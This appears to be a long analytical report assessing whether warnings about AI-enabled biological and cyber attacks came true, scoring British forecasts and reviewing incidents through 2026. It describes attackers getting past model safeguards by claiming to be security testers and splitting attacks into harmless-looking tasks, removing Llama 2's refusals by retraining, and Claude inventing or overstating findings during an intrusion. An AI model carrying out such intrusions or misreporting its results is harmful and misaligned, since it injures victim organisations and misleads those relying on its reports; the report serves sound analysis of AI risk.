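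Jia and colleagues cite the roughly 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects that American universities alone awarded in 2022 to show that many people can learn laboratory skills. The figure is also a problem for the view that a lack of skill is what prevents attacks. If so many people already have the basic skills, and those skills are enough, then biological attacks must be rare mainly because few people want to commit them or because something else stops those who try. AI would still add to the danger by making more people capable, but many already were when the warnings began.

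Repeating the trial with current models would help decide between the two readings. The group with models should now do clearly better if bad advice was the main problem, but the results should look much as they did in 2025 if the main problem was a lack of physical skill. The repeat would need to be larger. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that when only about 6 percent of people succeed, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. A trial would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Active Site had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent.

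Such trials are slow to organise. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation that helped set up this one, reports that it took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and that finding capable staff was a bigger obstacle than money. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, the models in the trial were out of date.

The forecasters who had seen the 2025 result expected little change. Their median prediction was that 7 percent of people with models would finish the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11 percent by 2030. If 25 percent of people with models and 5 percent of those without finished in a repeat, the forecasters would raise their median estimate of the outbreak risk in 2028 to 0.7 percent. These low forecasts support the sceptics, but a similar group of experts had expected that models would not match the best virologists on written tests until after 2030.

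## Cyberattack warnings from ChatGPT's release to the end of 2024

Cyberattackers work mostly with text and code, which language models can write directly, while a beginner who gets good advice about a biological virus still has to succeed in the laboratory. If a lack of hands-on skill held back biological misuse, AI should have helped hackers sooner. Cyberattacks were already common before ChatGPT, so counting them is little help in judging whether the warnings of 2022 to 2024 were right. It matters more whether AI changed what attackers could do or only how fast they did it.

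### The alarm over chatbots and malware

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Nineteen days later, three researchers at Check Point, a company that sells security products, published *OpwnAI* (Ben-Moshe, Gekker and Cohen, 2022). They used ChatGPT and Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, to produce every part of a simple attack. It began with a phishing email, a message that tricks someone into opening a file or giving up a password, and ended with a program that let the attacker control the victim's computer. The researchers wrote none of the code themselves, but they knew which parts an attack needs and asked for improvements when the first versions were crude. A beginner might not have been able to do either. They also conceded that simple procedures could defend against the attack.

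Check Point then looked for criminals using OpenAI's tools. Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023), published on January 6, describes three posts on underground forums from the last eleven days of December 2022. One person had made a program that steals files. Another, who said he had never written a script before, had made an encryption tool that could become ransomware if someone fixed its errors. The third had written code that looks up cryptocurrency prices, for use in an illegal marketplace. Check Point called the tools "pretty basic" but thought it "only a matter of time" before more sophisticated attackers made better use of AI. It also claimed that many of the criminals using OpenAI's tools had no development skills at all, although it identified only one of the three as lacking technical skill.

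Early commentary was fairly measured. Axios' *Hackers are already abusing ChatGPT to write malware* (2023) had an alarming headline but described the tools as low-level. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *ChatGPT-Written Malware* (2023) that the code "isn't that good, but it's a start", and that it mattered because it gave less skilled hackers new abilities. The security company Recorded Future judged in *I, Chatbot* (2023) that criminals using ChatGPT were a more immediate threat than governments.

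In March 2023, Europol, the European Union's police agency, published its report *ChatGPT* (2023), for which specialists from across the agency held workshops to find criminal uses for GPT-3.5. When they checked the newly released GPT-4, all of those uses still worked, and some of the harmful answers were more advanced. Europol acknowledged that all the information was freely available online, but argued that a chatbot made it much easier to understand and act on. It called the malicious tools that ChatGPT could write "still quite simple" but saw a "grim outlook" because they would inevitably improve "in the coming years", without giving a more exact date.

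Europol also wrote that malicious actors had quickly used ChatGPT to create malware. It cited Check Point's December post, which describes malware that Check Point's own researchers made. The January post about the forums would have been better evidence. Europol relied on Check Point for this claim, so it did not independently confirm Check Point's findings.

Statistics from the period have similar problems. Darktrace, also a security company, found 135 percent more "novel" email attacks in the first two months of 2023, according to the TechRadar article *Microsoft report claims US opponents are gearing up for an AI war*. The rise coincided with the spread of ChatGPT, but a count of unusual emails does not show how many were AI-generated.

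Check Point, Recorded Future and Darktrace all benefit when customers worry about new kinds of attack, which is a reason to check their claims. But Check Point was open about how crude its examples were, and its narrowest claim, that some criminals had begun using ChatGPT to write simple tools, was true in January 2023. Neither Check Point nor Europol tested the more important claim, that chatbots let unskilled people do things they could not have done with the ready-made tools and tutorials already online.

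### Official forecasts with a horizon

In October 2023, shortly before hosting an international summit on AI safety, the British government published *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, a forecast that drew partly on intelligence assessments. It predicted that generative AI would almost certainly help less sophisticated attackers carry out attacks that had been beyond them, and was highly likely to make scams and ransomware more frequent and more sophisticated. However, the government expected AI to amplify existing risks more than create new ones. It thought criminals were less likely to succeed in making novel malware, and that AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025".

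These words have fixed meanings. British intelligence analysts use a "probability yardstick" that gives each term a range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

By "unlikely" on this scale, the government meant that fully automated hacking had a chance of roughly 30 percent, while many readers would have taken the word to mean 10 percent or less. The date is less exact than the probability, since "by 2025" could mean before the year began or before it ended. Elsewhere the government referred to "the next 18 months", which would run to April 2025.

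The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) used the same standard in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, its January 24, 2024 assessment of the next two years. Its main prediction was that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks. Until 2025, the increase would come from improvements to existing methods, which would help some types of attacker and some activities more than others.

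| Activity | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Less skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Phishing, other deception and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Making malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
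| Moving through a network after breaking in | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

On the NCSC's scale, "uplift" on its own ranks above "minimal" and "moderate" uplift and below "significant" uplift. The NCSC expected unskilled attackers writing phishing messages to gain the most, and it thought this easier access would likely add to the threat from ransomware.

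The NCSC thought advanced uses, such as malware that evades security filters, were unlikely before 2025. It also thought they were highly likely to remain limited to attackers with good training data, money and expertise in both AI and hacking. It saw a realistic possibility that the most capable states already had enough malware to train a model to produce malware that evades filters.

One part of the NCSC's forecast is hard to score because its text and table conflict about who benefits from AI help with malware and exploits. The NCSC wrote in the text that any limited help would highly likely go only to attackers who were already capable, but it showed novices gaining more than organised criminals in the table. The phrase "from a low base" partly explains the conflict, since a novice can improve a lot and still produce poor malware.

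In its forecast, the NCSC also assumed that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", which it defined loosely as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society. This was reasonable for a two-year forecast, but if attackers had gained far more than the NCSC expected, it could have attributed the difference to a breakthrough rather than to an error in its forecast.

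### Agents that exploited known flaws

In April 2024, academic researchers Fang, Bindu and colleagues reported in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* that AI agents could already exploit such flaws on their own. An AI agent is a system in which a language model uses tools such as a web browser and a command line and acts on the results. A one-day vulnerability is a flaw that has become public but that some users have not yet patched. The team collected 15 of them, all in software it could run in an isolated environment, and gave the agent up to five attempts at each.

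GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87 percent) when given their public descriptions. Nine other models, including GPT-3.5, exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 correctly identified five flaws and exploited only one, so both finding and exploiting them were hard.

The success rate was 87 percent with five attempts per flaw, but 40 percent with a single attempt. The sample was also small, at 15 flaws. If it were random, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 87 percent rate would run from about 60 to 98 percent. It was not random, because the team had to leave out closed-source software and flaws it could not reproduce.

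Fang and colleagues estimated that the agent cost \$3.52 per attempt, or \$8.80 per successful exploit. They estimated that a human expert would cost \$25, assuming half an hour of work at \$50 an hour. The saving is modest, but an attacker can run many copies of an agent more easily than hire many experts.

The security researcher Chris Rohlf objected in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) that the agent could search the web. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, all linked from the US government's vulnerability database and most only a few lines long, so the agent may have copied an existing attack. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw, without internet access, it failed. Nobody outside the team could check what the agent had done, because the paper came without code, prompts or outputs. Fang and colleagues said OpenAI had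 asked them not to publish the prompts.

Rohlf's objection seriously weakens the claim that GPT-4 could work out attacks for itself, but it does not explain every success. GPT-4 exploited at least two flaws for which he had found no public exploit. The other models failed with the same tools, so even finding and applying someone else's exploit took an ability they lacked. Real attackers can search the web too, and a system that cheaply found and applied public exploits against many targets would be useful to them. Rohlf accepted that GPT-4 was valuable for automation, but he thought existing tools already automated much of this work and that AI helped defenders far more than attackers.

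A later 2024 paper reported that teams of agents could exploit flaws they had not known about beforehand. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, acknowledges that earlier agents had performed poorly on such flaws. The models of 2026 are much stronger. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser. The word "autonomous" describes that result much better than it describes GPT-4's exploitation of flaws in April 2024.

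### What attackers did with AI by the end of 2024

Companies that run AI models can see some of what attackers ask the models. On February 14, 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft reported on five hacking groups linked to governments, two to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), the groups mostly used its models to look up public information, translate text, debug code and do basic programming. Some also drafted material they probably meant to use in phishing. The Russian group researched satellite communications and radar.

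Microsoft concluded in *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) that attacker groups were using AI as "another productivity tool". It had found no significant attacks using the models it monitored closely, and no particularly novel techniques. OpenAI closed the groups' accounts and said their behaviour matched the results of earlier tests with outside experts, which had found that GPT-4 offered only "limited, incremental capabilities" for cyberattacks beyond what existing tools without AI could do. The "not yet" explanation requires direct evidence of this kind.

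Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) covered a larger sample, describing how government-backed groups from more than 20 countries had used the company's Gemini chatbot. Iranian groups used it most, for tasks such as researching defence organisations and known software flaws. Chinese groups often behaved like IT staff trying to fix or automate something. North Korean groups researched jobs and drafted cover letters, probably to help the government place its own workers in Western companies under false pretences. Google saw productivity gains but no new capabilities, and concluded that AI was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be".

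Google said the models gave skilled attackers a framework similar to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, established toolkits that both security testers and criminals use. It thought less skilled attackers could use the models to learn and to build tools faster.

Safeguards may explain part of what Google saw. Gemini helped with ordinary tasks but refused more elaborate or openly malicious requests. A few attackers copied jailbreak prompts from the internet, failed, and in at least one case gave up. Google's findings therefore don't show what they could have done with an unrestricted model. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also saw only the accounts they could link to known groups, and a careful attacker could have run a model on a private computer. All three companies sell AI, and Microsoft and Google also sell security services, so they had the same mixed commercial motives as Anthropic.

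The reports are also a poor test of the earliest warnings, because they mostly cover different attackers. Check Point and Europol had worried most about criminals with little skill, whereas OpenAI, Microsoft and Google mostly described government-backed groups, which already had skilled staff. The finding that AI gave these groups nothing new may not apply to beginners.

The NCSC (2024) stated in its annual review that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks, which it had forecast in January in almost the same words. The January assessment had proposed treating a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks as a sign that attackers were using AI effectively. That is a poor test, because attacks can increase for many other reasons. A proper test would need an estimate of how many attacks would have happened without AI.

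The two British forecasts were more accurate about the limits of AI. Nothing that Microsoft, OpenAI or Google reported came close to fully automated hacking by the start of 2025. If the government's "unlikely" meant 30 percent, its forecast on fully automated hacking has a Brier score of 0.09, which is good, though a forecast of 5 percent would have scored 0.0025. The NCSC's prediction that advanced uses were unlikely before 2025 also fits what the companies saw.

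This makes "not yet" a more credible explanation for the official forecasts than for the alarm of early 2023. The NCSC had said beforehand that advanced uses would probably have to wait, and it had given a date. In November 2025, within the NCSC's two-year period, Google (2025) reported that attackers had moved beyond productivity gains and were deploying new AI-enabled malware in active operations.

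## AI-driven intrusions and vulnerability discovery since 2025

The state-backed hackers whom Microsoft, OpenAI and Google observed in 2024 asked AI models for help but did the hacking themselves. During 2025, some attackers began using AI models to carry out the hacking. Because companies detected and described several of these attacks, people can check the cyber warnings against real events, which they cannot yet do with the warnings about biology.

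### One criminal and seventeen organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and demand money for keeping it secret. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

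Claude Code looked for vulnerable remote-access systems, collected passwords, helped the criminal explore victims' networks, and disguised tools that security software had caught. It also sorted the stolen files, analysed victims' finances to suggest ransom amounts, and drafted the threatening notes. The demands usually ranged from \$75,000 to \$500,000 but were occasionally higher. Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid.

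Anthropic has given two accounts of how much of this campaign Claude ran itself. According to OODA Loop, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". In November, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described people as "very much in the loop" in the same campaign. The November account fits the details better, because the criminal had given Claude Code a file of standing instructions that a beginner would probably have struggled to write, with preferred attack methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. The case is good evidence that one capable person using Claude could do the work of a team.

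In its August report, Anthropic also described people with few technical skills using AI to develop ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Anthropic thought this work would once have required years of training. It also found North Korean operatives in remote technology jobs who seemed unable to do basic technical tasks without AI. Check Point had made a similar claim about unskilled criminals in January 2023, based on three forum posts. The evidence was much better by August 2025, although nobody had compared these people with others who had only ordinary tools.

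### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The attackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

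Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It did not explain how it measured this, but it gave times for two episodes. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, while a person spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to take. People therefore supplied about 1 to 14 percent of the working time in these episodes.

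People contributed more than their working time suggests. They chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to attacking, when to use stolen passwords, and which data to copy. They also had to check Claude's results, because the model often overstated its findings. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

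Some security researchers doubted the report. Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no technical indicators, such as network addresses or file signatures, that other companies could use to look for the same attackers. Dan Tentler found it hard to believe that attackers were getting so much more out of these models than other users did.

The first complaint is fair, and it means that outsiders cannot verify the figure of 80 to 90 percent. Anthropic argued that the attack's peak speed of several operations per second proved that the model was working autonomously. A person could not have typed each request that fast, but ordinary scanning software can match that speed and the attackers relied on standard open-source tools, so speed alone cannot show who or what was making the decisions. Outsiders could learn that from Claude's conversation logs, but Anthropic has not released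 them. Simple exaggeration is less likely because Anthropic sells the product that it says broke into government agencies, and it volunteered that the product had invented results. It seems safe to conclude that the model did most of the hands-on work, but not to rely on the exact percentage.

If this was the first documented intrusion run mainly by AI, it came almost 33 months after Check Point's first article on ChatGPT and malware, published on December 19, 2022. Anthropic published its report nearly 35 months after that article. The extortion campaign came about 30 or 31 months after it. Anthropic said in its November report that it had identified the campaign in June 2025, while The Hacker News (2025) dates it to July.

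### Attacks in 2026

Over the next year, more attackers divided the work this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In several of them, according to The Pioneer's *Anthropic foils AI misuse for cyber, bio threats* (2026), groups of AI agents scouted the targets, broke in and stole data, while people mostly chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

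One group, which Anthropic linked to the Russian state, used AI to register web addresses, set up servers, send phishing emails and watch for successful break-ins. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations the group had targeted, including ministries, embassies and defence companies. That number covers planning and scouting as well as live operations, so there may be far fewer victims. CyberScoop lists two other cases from the report: a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits, and breaches by people affiliated with the criminal group ShinyHunters.

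Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases for the report and said that they were not typical, so they do not support a broad claim about hackers in general. CyberScoop made such a claim when it summarised the report as showing that AI had removed the skill advantage of state-sponsored hackers over lone criminals.

A larger sample suggests that most misuse was still simpler. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic warns AI is helping lower the bar for up-and-coming hackers* reports that 67 percent of them had used AI to write malware, while only 7 percent (about 58 accounts) had used it to help with lateral movement, which means moving from one computer to others inside a network. However, attackers' use of AI was shifting towards these later stages of an intrusion.

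### Measured ability and the first High ratings

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured models' hacking ability over the same period. It gives each model tasks that involve finding and exploiting security weaknesses, and estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It calculates a "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

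If the horizon starts at $h_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it is

$$h(t) = h_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}.$$

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would grow to about 27 minutes after half a year at the first rate and about 39 at the second. Claude Mythos Preview, announced a little over six months after Sonnet 4.5, solved all six tasks rated at more than eight hours on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 may have been somewhat below the trend for the best models, but this would explain only a small part of the gap between the projections and Mythos Preview's results.

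AISI limited how much text the models could process, which lowered their scores. Without the limit, the best models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. The estimates for long tasks are also rough, because they depend on only those six tasks and because few human experts had been timed on them.

AISI also runs simulated attacks on small company networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps. By May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could easily explain the difference between the two models (p = 0.37). Mythos Preview also completed the second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The model began each attack with access to the network, which nobody was defending. AISI therefore cautions that these results do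 not show how well models would perform against defended systems.

Developers' ratings of their own models' cyber capabilities changed later than the attacks did. In spring 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro set off Google DeepMind's early-warning alert for cyber but did not reach the Critical Capability Level. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber in February 2026, when it applied that rating to GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could automate a whole attack. Anthropic has no cyber threshold.

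OpenAI first rated a model High for cyber capability almost five months after Anthropic detected the espionage campaign, which suggests that threshold judgements are a poor guide to when a cyber warning came true. Anyone who waited for a company to announce High capability before expecting AI-run intrusions would have waited too long. The comparison is imperfect, because the rating was for an OpenAI model while the campaign used Claude, and OpenAI's threshold requires more automation than the campaign showed.

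### AI in the hands of defenders

Defenders also gained from these abilities, often before attackers did. In late 2024, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found an exploitable flaw in the widely used database software SQLite before the faulty code reached an official release. In July 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had helped it find another SQLite flaw, which attackers already knew about and were preparing to use.

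The US defence research agency DARPA tested automated defence in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The finalists' systems had to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 flaws the organisers had planted, repaired 43 of them, and also found 18 real flaws. The systems combined language models with older methods of testing software, so the results do not measure what a model can do alone.

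The largest attempt to give defenders a head start was Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, a programme named in Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) values the initiative at more than \$100 million.

Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. Some pointed out that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and AISI found a small difference between the two models on "The Last Ones", which gives them some support. If another company's model is nearly as capable, restricting Mythos Preview delays attackers less than Anthropic hoped, but this does not suggest that either model is weak.

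Only one of the 2026 misuse cases in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos models. It was a case of illicit distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers to copy its abilities. In the other cases, the attackers used the less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Restrictions and safeguards may have kept them from using the strongest models. The weaker models may also have been good enough, or investigators may not yet have found misuse of the stronger ones, since Fable had been public for less than three months when the reporting period ended.

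### The PHP scare of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites. According to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026), researchers found several bugs in the language in 2024 but did not think anyone could exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In 2026 the security company Calif, with help from AI, built working exploits for the flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell. Calif told the PHP Foundation, which spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before releasing them publicly on October 21.

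Many people expected a wave of attacks on sites that had not installed the fixes, and banks in Japan went offline. By October 22, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). A day later, experts told Greig that most of the exploits in circulation worked only under ideal laboratory conditions (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*).

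Several early reports of successful attacks turned out to be unsupported. The security company Sophos withdrew one. Palo Alto Networks withdrew another, about a European government agency, because it could not confirm that the attackers had got in through PHP. Both companies sell protection against such attacks, but they withdrew the reports within days.

By October 26, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers he had set up to be easy to exploit. A laboratory in Delft had counted more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no widespread exploitation and no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation.

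On October 29, however, Greig (2026) reported in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful exploitations. Another company, Dream, described a suspected Chinese campaign that had broken into 24 firewalls, most of them on October 23 and 24. The attacker had started with about 19,000 firewalls and narrowed the list to 240. On 22 of the 24, the attacker only left a way back in. The other two appeared to belong to an environment affiliated with the US government, and there the attacker also stole passwords and other data.

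Dream found that the attacker had installed Claude Code and used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, but that does not show how much of the work the models did. The attacker had a private exploit tailored to the firewalls and had to combine it with a second flaw to gain full control.

Whittaker, who had expected mass hacks himself, attributes their absence to the quiet distribution of fixes and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws. On December 3, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. If Whittaker is right, the absence of a disaster is not evidence that the danger was imaginary, because the warning changed the outcome. The case also differs from the usual "not yet" explanation because Calif's exploits already existed and other factors limited the harm.

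### Scoring the British forecasts

The table compares the British forecasts of October 2023 and January 2024 with these events. A forecast is "on time" if it came true within its period, or if it correctly expected something not to happen in that period. It is "early" if the danger arrived later than forecast, and "late" if the danger arrived sooner. It is "wrong" if it was mistaken about what attackers would need. The NCSC's period ran to January 24, 2026, and the government's "to 2025" is taken to include 2025.

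| Forecast | Stated probability | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government: less skilled people carry out attacks that had been beyond them | 95–100% | By August 2025, people with few skills had developed ransomware with AI | On time |
| UK government: AI fully automates hacking | 25–35% | People still approved the main steps in September 2025 | On time (it did not happen) |
| NCSC: AI makes attacks more numerous and more damaging | 95–100% | AI increased the reach of known campaigns, but nobody can separate its effect on the total number | On time for damage, unclear for number |
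| NCSC: advanced uses appear before 2025 | 25–35% | Companies reported none | On time (it did not happen) |
| NCSC: AI helps thieves pick out valuable data | 80–90% | Claude did this in both 2025 campaigns | On time |
| NCSC: capable groups sell AI-enabled tools | 95–100% | AI-generated ransomware was on sale by August 2025 | On time |
| NCSC: only already capable attackers get help with malware and exploits | 80–90% | People with few skills got such help by August 2025 | Late |
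| NCSC: sophisticated uses require good training data, money, and expertise in both AI and hacking | 80–90% | One criminal used a commercial coding agent | Wrong |

None of these forecasts was early, although the first would be if "to 2025" meant the start of that year. The two forecasts that missed badly both underestimated the danger, and for the same reason. The NCSC expected attackers to need their own data to train models for advanced attacks. Instead, attackers used existing commercial models and got past the safeguards with a cover story. The NCSC had seen a realistic possibility that data and expertise would matter less over time, but it did not expect this so soon.

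The NCSC made a similar mistake when it forecast little or no uplift in lateral movement. Claude helped with lateral movement in both 2025 campaigns. This forecast is not in the table because the NCSC gave no probability for it.

With each range taken at its midpoint and the third forecast counted as true, the eight forecasts have an average Brier score of about 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50 percent. Without the last two forecasts, which were confident and wrong, the average would be an excellent 0.03. These figures depend on which sentences one treats as forecasts and on generous readings of some outcomes.

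Other predictions are too vague to score. The UK government thought criminals were "less likely" to succeed in creating novel malware, but it did not define "novel". The criminal in the extortion campaign had Claude write new code for hiding network traffic, which might or might not count.

### Why cyber is a better test of "not yet"

The number of attempts makes the biggest difference. Suppose that $n$ groups a year try to run an attack mainly with AI, that a share $p$ succeed, and that outsiders learn about a share $s$ of the successes. If the attacks are independent, the probability of a year with no known case is approximately

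$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-nps}.$$

With 50 groups, a success rate of 20 percent and 20 percent of successes becoming public (all invented figures), there would be an average of two known cases a year. The probability of two years with none, such as 2023 and 2024, would then be about 2 percent. Two such years would be about 55 times as likely if models lacked the capability as if they had it. For biological attacks, using the 0.8 percent yearly chance from the earlier example, the ratio would be only about 1.02.

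The cyber result depends heavily on what share of successes become public. If only 5 percent did, the ratio would fall from 55 to about 2.7. The share was probably low at first, because AI companies published little about misuse before 2024. Even now, a week without reports is very weak evidence that nothing happened, because reports can come late. The firewall attacks of October 23 and 24 became public five days later, and Anthropic took about two months to publish its account of the espionage campaign.

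The order of events also supports "not yet". Attackers were already using chatbots in 2023 and 2024, so they had the motive and at least some access. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and within about five months a criminal was using it against 17 organisations. Attackers' motives had not changed much, but their tools had improved a great deal. A lack of capability explains the timing better than a lack of interested attackers.

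Safeguards explain less of the delay. In both 2025 campaigns, attackers got past them by claiming to be security testers. Safeguards may have mattered more in 2026, because the most capable models were either restricted or had stronger protections.

The cyber cases show that an early warning can come true once models improve, but they are not evidence that laboratory work will become easier in the same way.

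### What has still not happened

There is no public evidence of an advanced attack on a real, defended target in which AI did everything from choosing the victim to using the stolen data. In May 2025, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* called fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027", meaning a probability of about 30 percent, and said that skilled people would have to stay involved. The espionage campaign four months later came close to such an attack, but people still made the main decisions. In the 2026 cases, people still chose targets and reviewed results.

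AI has also not led to a known wave of successful attacks across a large share of the internet. The PHP flaws gave attackers an unusually good opportunity, but as of late October only dozens of victims had been confirmed. Attackers may do better with a flaw that is easier to exploit or that they find before a fix exists.

The harm in the main documented campaigns was mostly theft, extortion and spying. These are serious crimes, but the public record does not show that any of the campaigns caused mass deaths or a long failure of essential services. AI has therefore helped attackers break into more organisations, as some warnings predicted, but it has not caused the cyber catastrophe that other warnings described.

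The next evidence may come from AISI's tests on simulated networks. AISI is adding active defences to these networks, which will show whether models that can take over an undefended company can also take over an actively defended one.

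## Warnings about open-weight models

The firewall attacker of October 2026 used DeepSeek and Kimi. Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download and alter their trained parameters, or weights. A company that offers a closed model can refuse requests, ban accounts or withdraw the model, but nobody can do this to a downloaded copy. Safeguards may explain why attackers got little from closed models, but they are a poor explanation for why attackers got little from open ones. Warnings about open models therefore depend more directly on what the models can do.

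### The Llama 2 experiment

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, tested what happens when someone removes a model's safeguards. They recruited 17 people, from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, and asked them to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus for use as a weapon. They chose that virus because people now have enough immunity to related strains that it would probably fail to spread. Two of the researchers, Soice and Esvelt, had also written up the MIT classroom exercise four months before this paper.

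Participants questioned the standard version of Llama-2-70B, then the largest open-weight language model, and a version nicknamed "Spicy" that outside developers had retrained to answer anything. The team told participants to state their pretended intentions openly so that even the weak safeguards of 2023 would catch their requests, and the standard version could stand in for a future model with near-perfect safeguards.

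The standard version almost always refused, while Spicy nearly always tried to help. After one to three hours, no participant had all the information needed to obtain the virus, though one came very close. The researchers could get everything on their checklist from Spicy in under an hour, but they had already worked out the answers and knew which of Spicy's to ignore. Participants lost considerable time to false answers.

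The experiment is good evidence that people can remove a model's safeguards once its weights are released. Gopal and colleagues estimated that training a model like Llama 2 would cost \$3 million to \$6 million in rented computing power, while removing its safeguards had cost \$200. The experiment is much weaker evidence of danger, because no group attempted the task with only a search engine.

Gopal and colleagues wrote that the models of 2023 "arguably have not yet crossed the threshold" at which releasing weights does more harm than good. They then added, "Future models will," but gave no date and no test for recognising when a model had crossed it. When discussing policy, they also slipped into the present tense, writing that large models "can easily be tuned in ways that can threaten millions of lives".

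### The dispute over the missing comparison

About a week after the paper appeared, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) argued in *Propaganda or Science* that a case against open models needs evidence that models supply information people cannot easily get elsewhere, and that lacking this information is a serious obstacle to making a weapon. 1a3orn's main target was a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, whose only experimental evidence on the subject was the MIT classroom exercise. That exercise had no "just google it" baseline, and neither did Gopal's study, which came out while 1a3orn was writing.

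1a3orn also thought the experiment was irrelevant to its conclusion. If the danger lies in future models, showing that Llama 2 can repeat published information, somewhat less accurately than a search engine, does not help establish it. The argument that models make knowledge easier to use would also have counted against search engines when they were new.

One author replied that a search-only group would have made the study much more rigorous, and agreed that the results did not show current open models increasing the risk from non-experts. The author stood by the claim about future models, arguing that they would make fewer errors and could act as cheap expert tutors. The author also asked whether the sceptics would bet that language models would have almost no effect on biological research over the next three to ten years and, if not, why weapons would be an exception.

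This is a good reply to anyone who thinks models will never help, but it doesn't show how much they will help. One commenter pointed out that electric lighting and paper also help people make weapons. A model could speed up biology in general and still leave an untrained attacker unable to complete the lab work, as most participants in the 2025 trial were.

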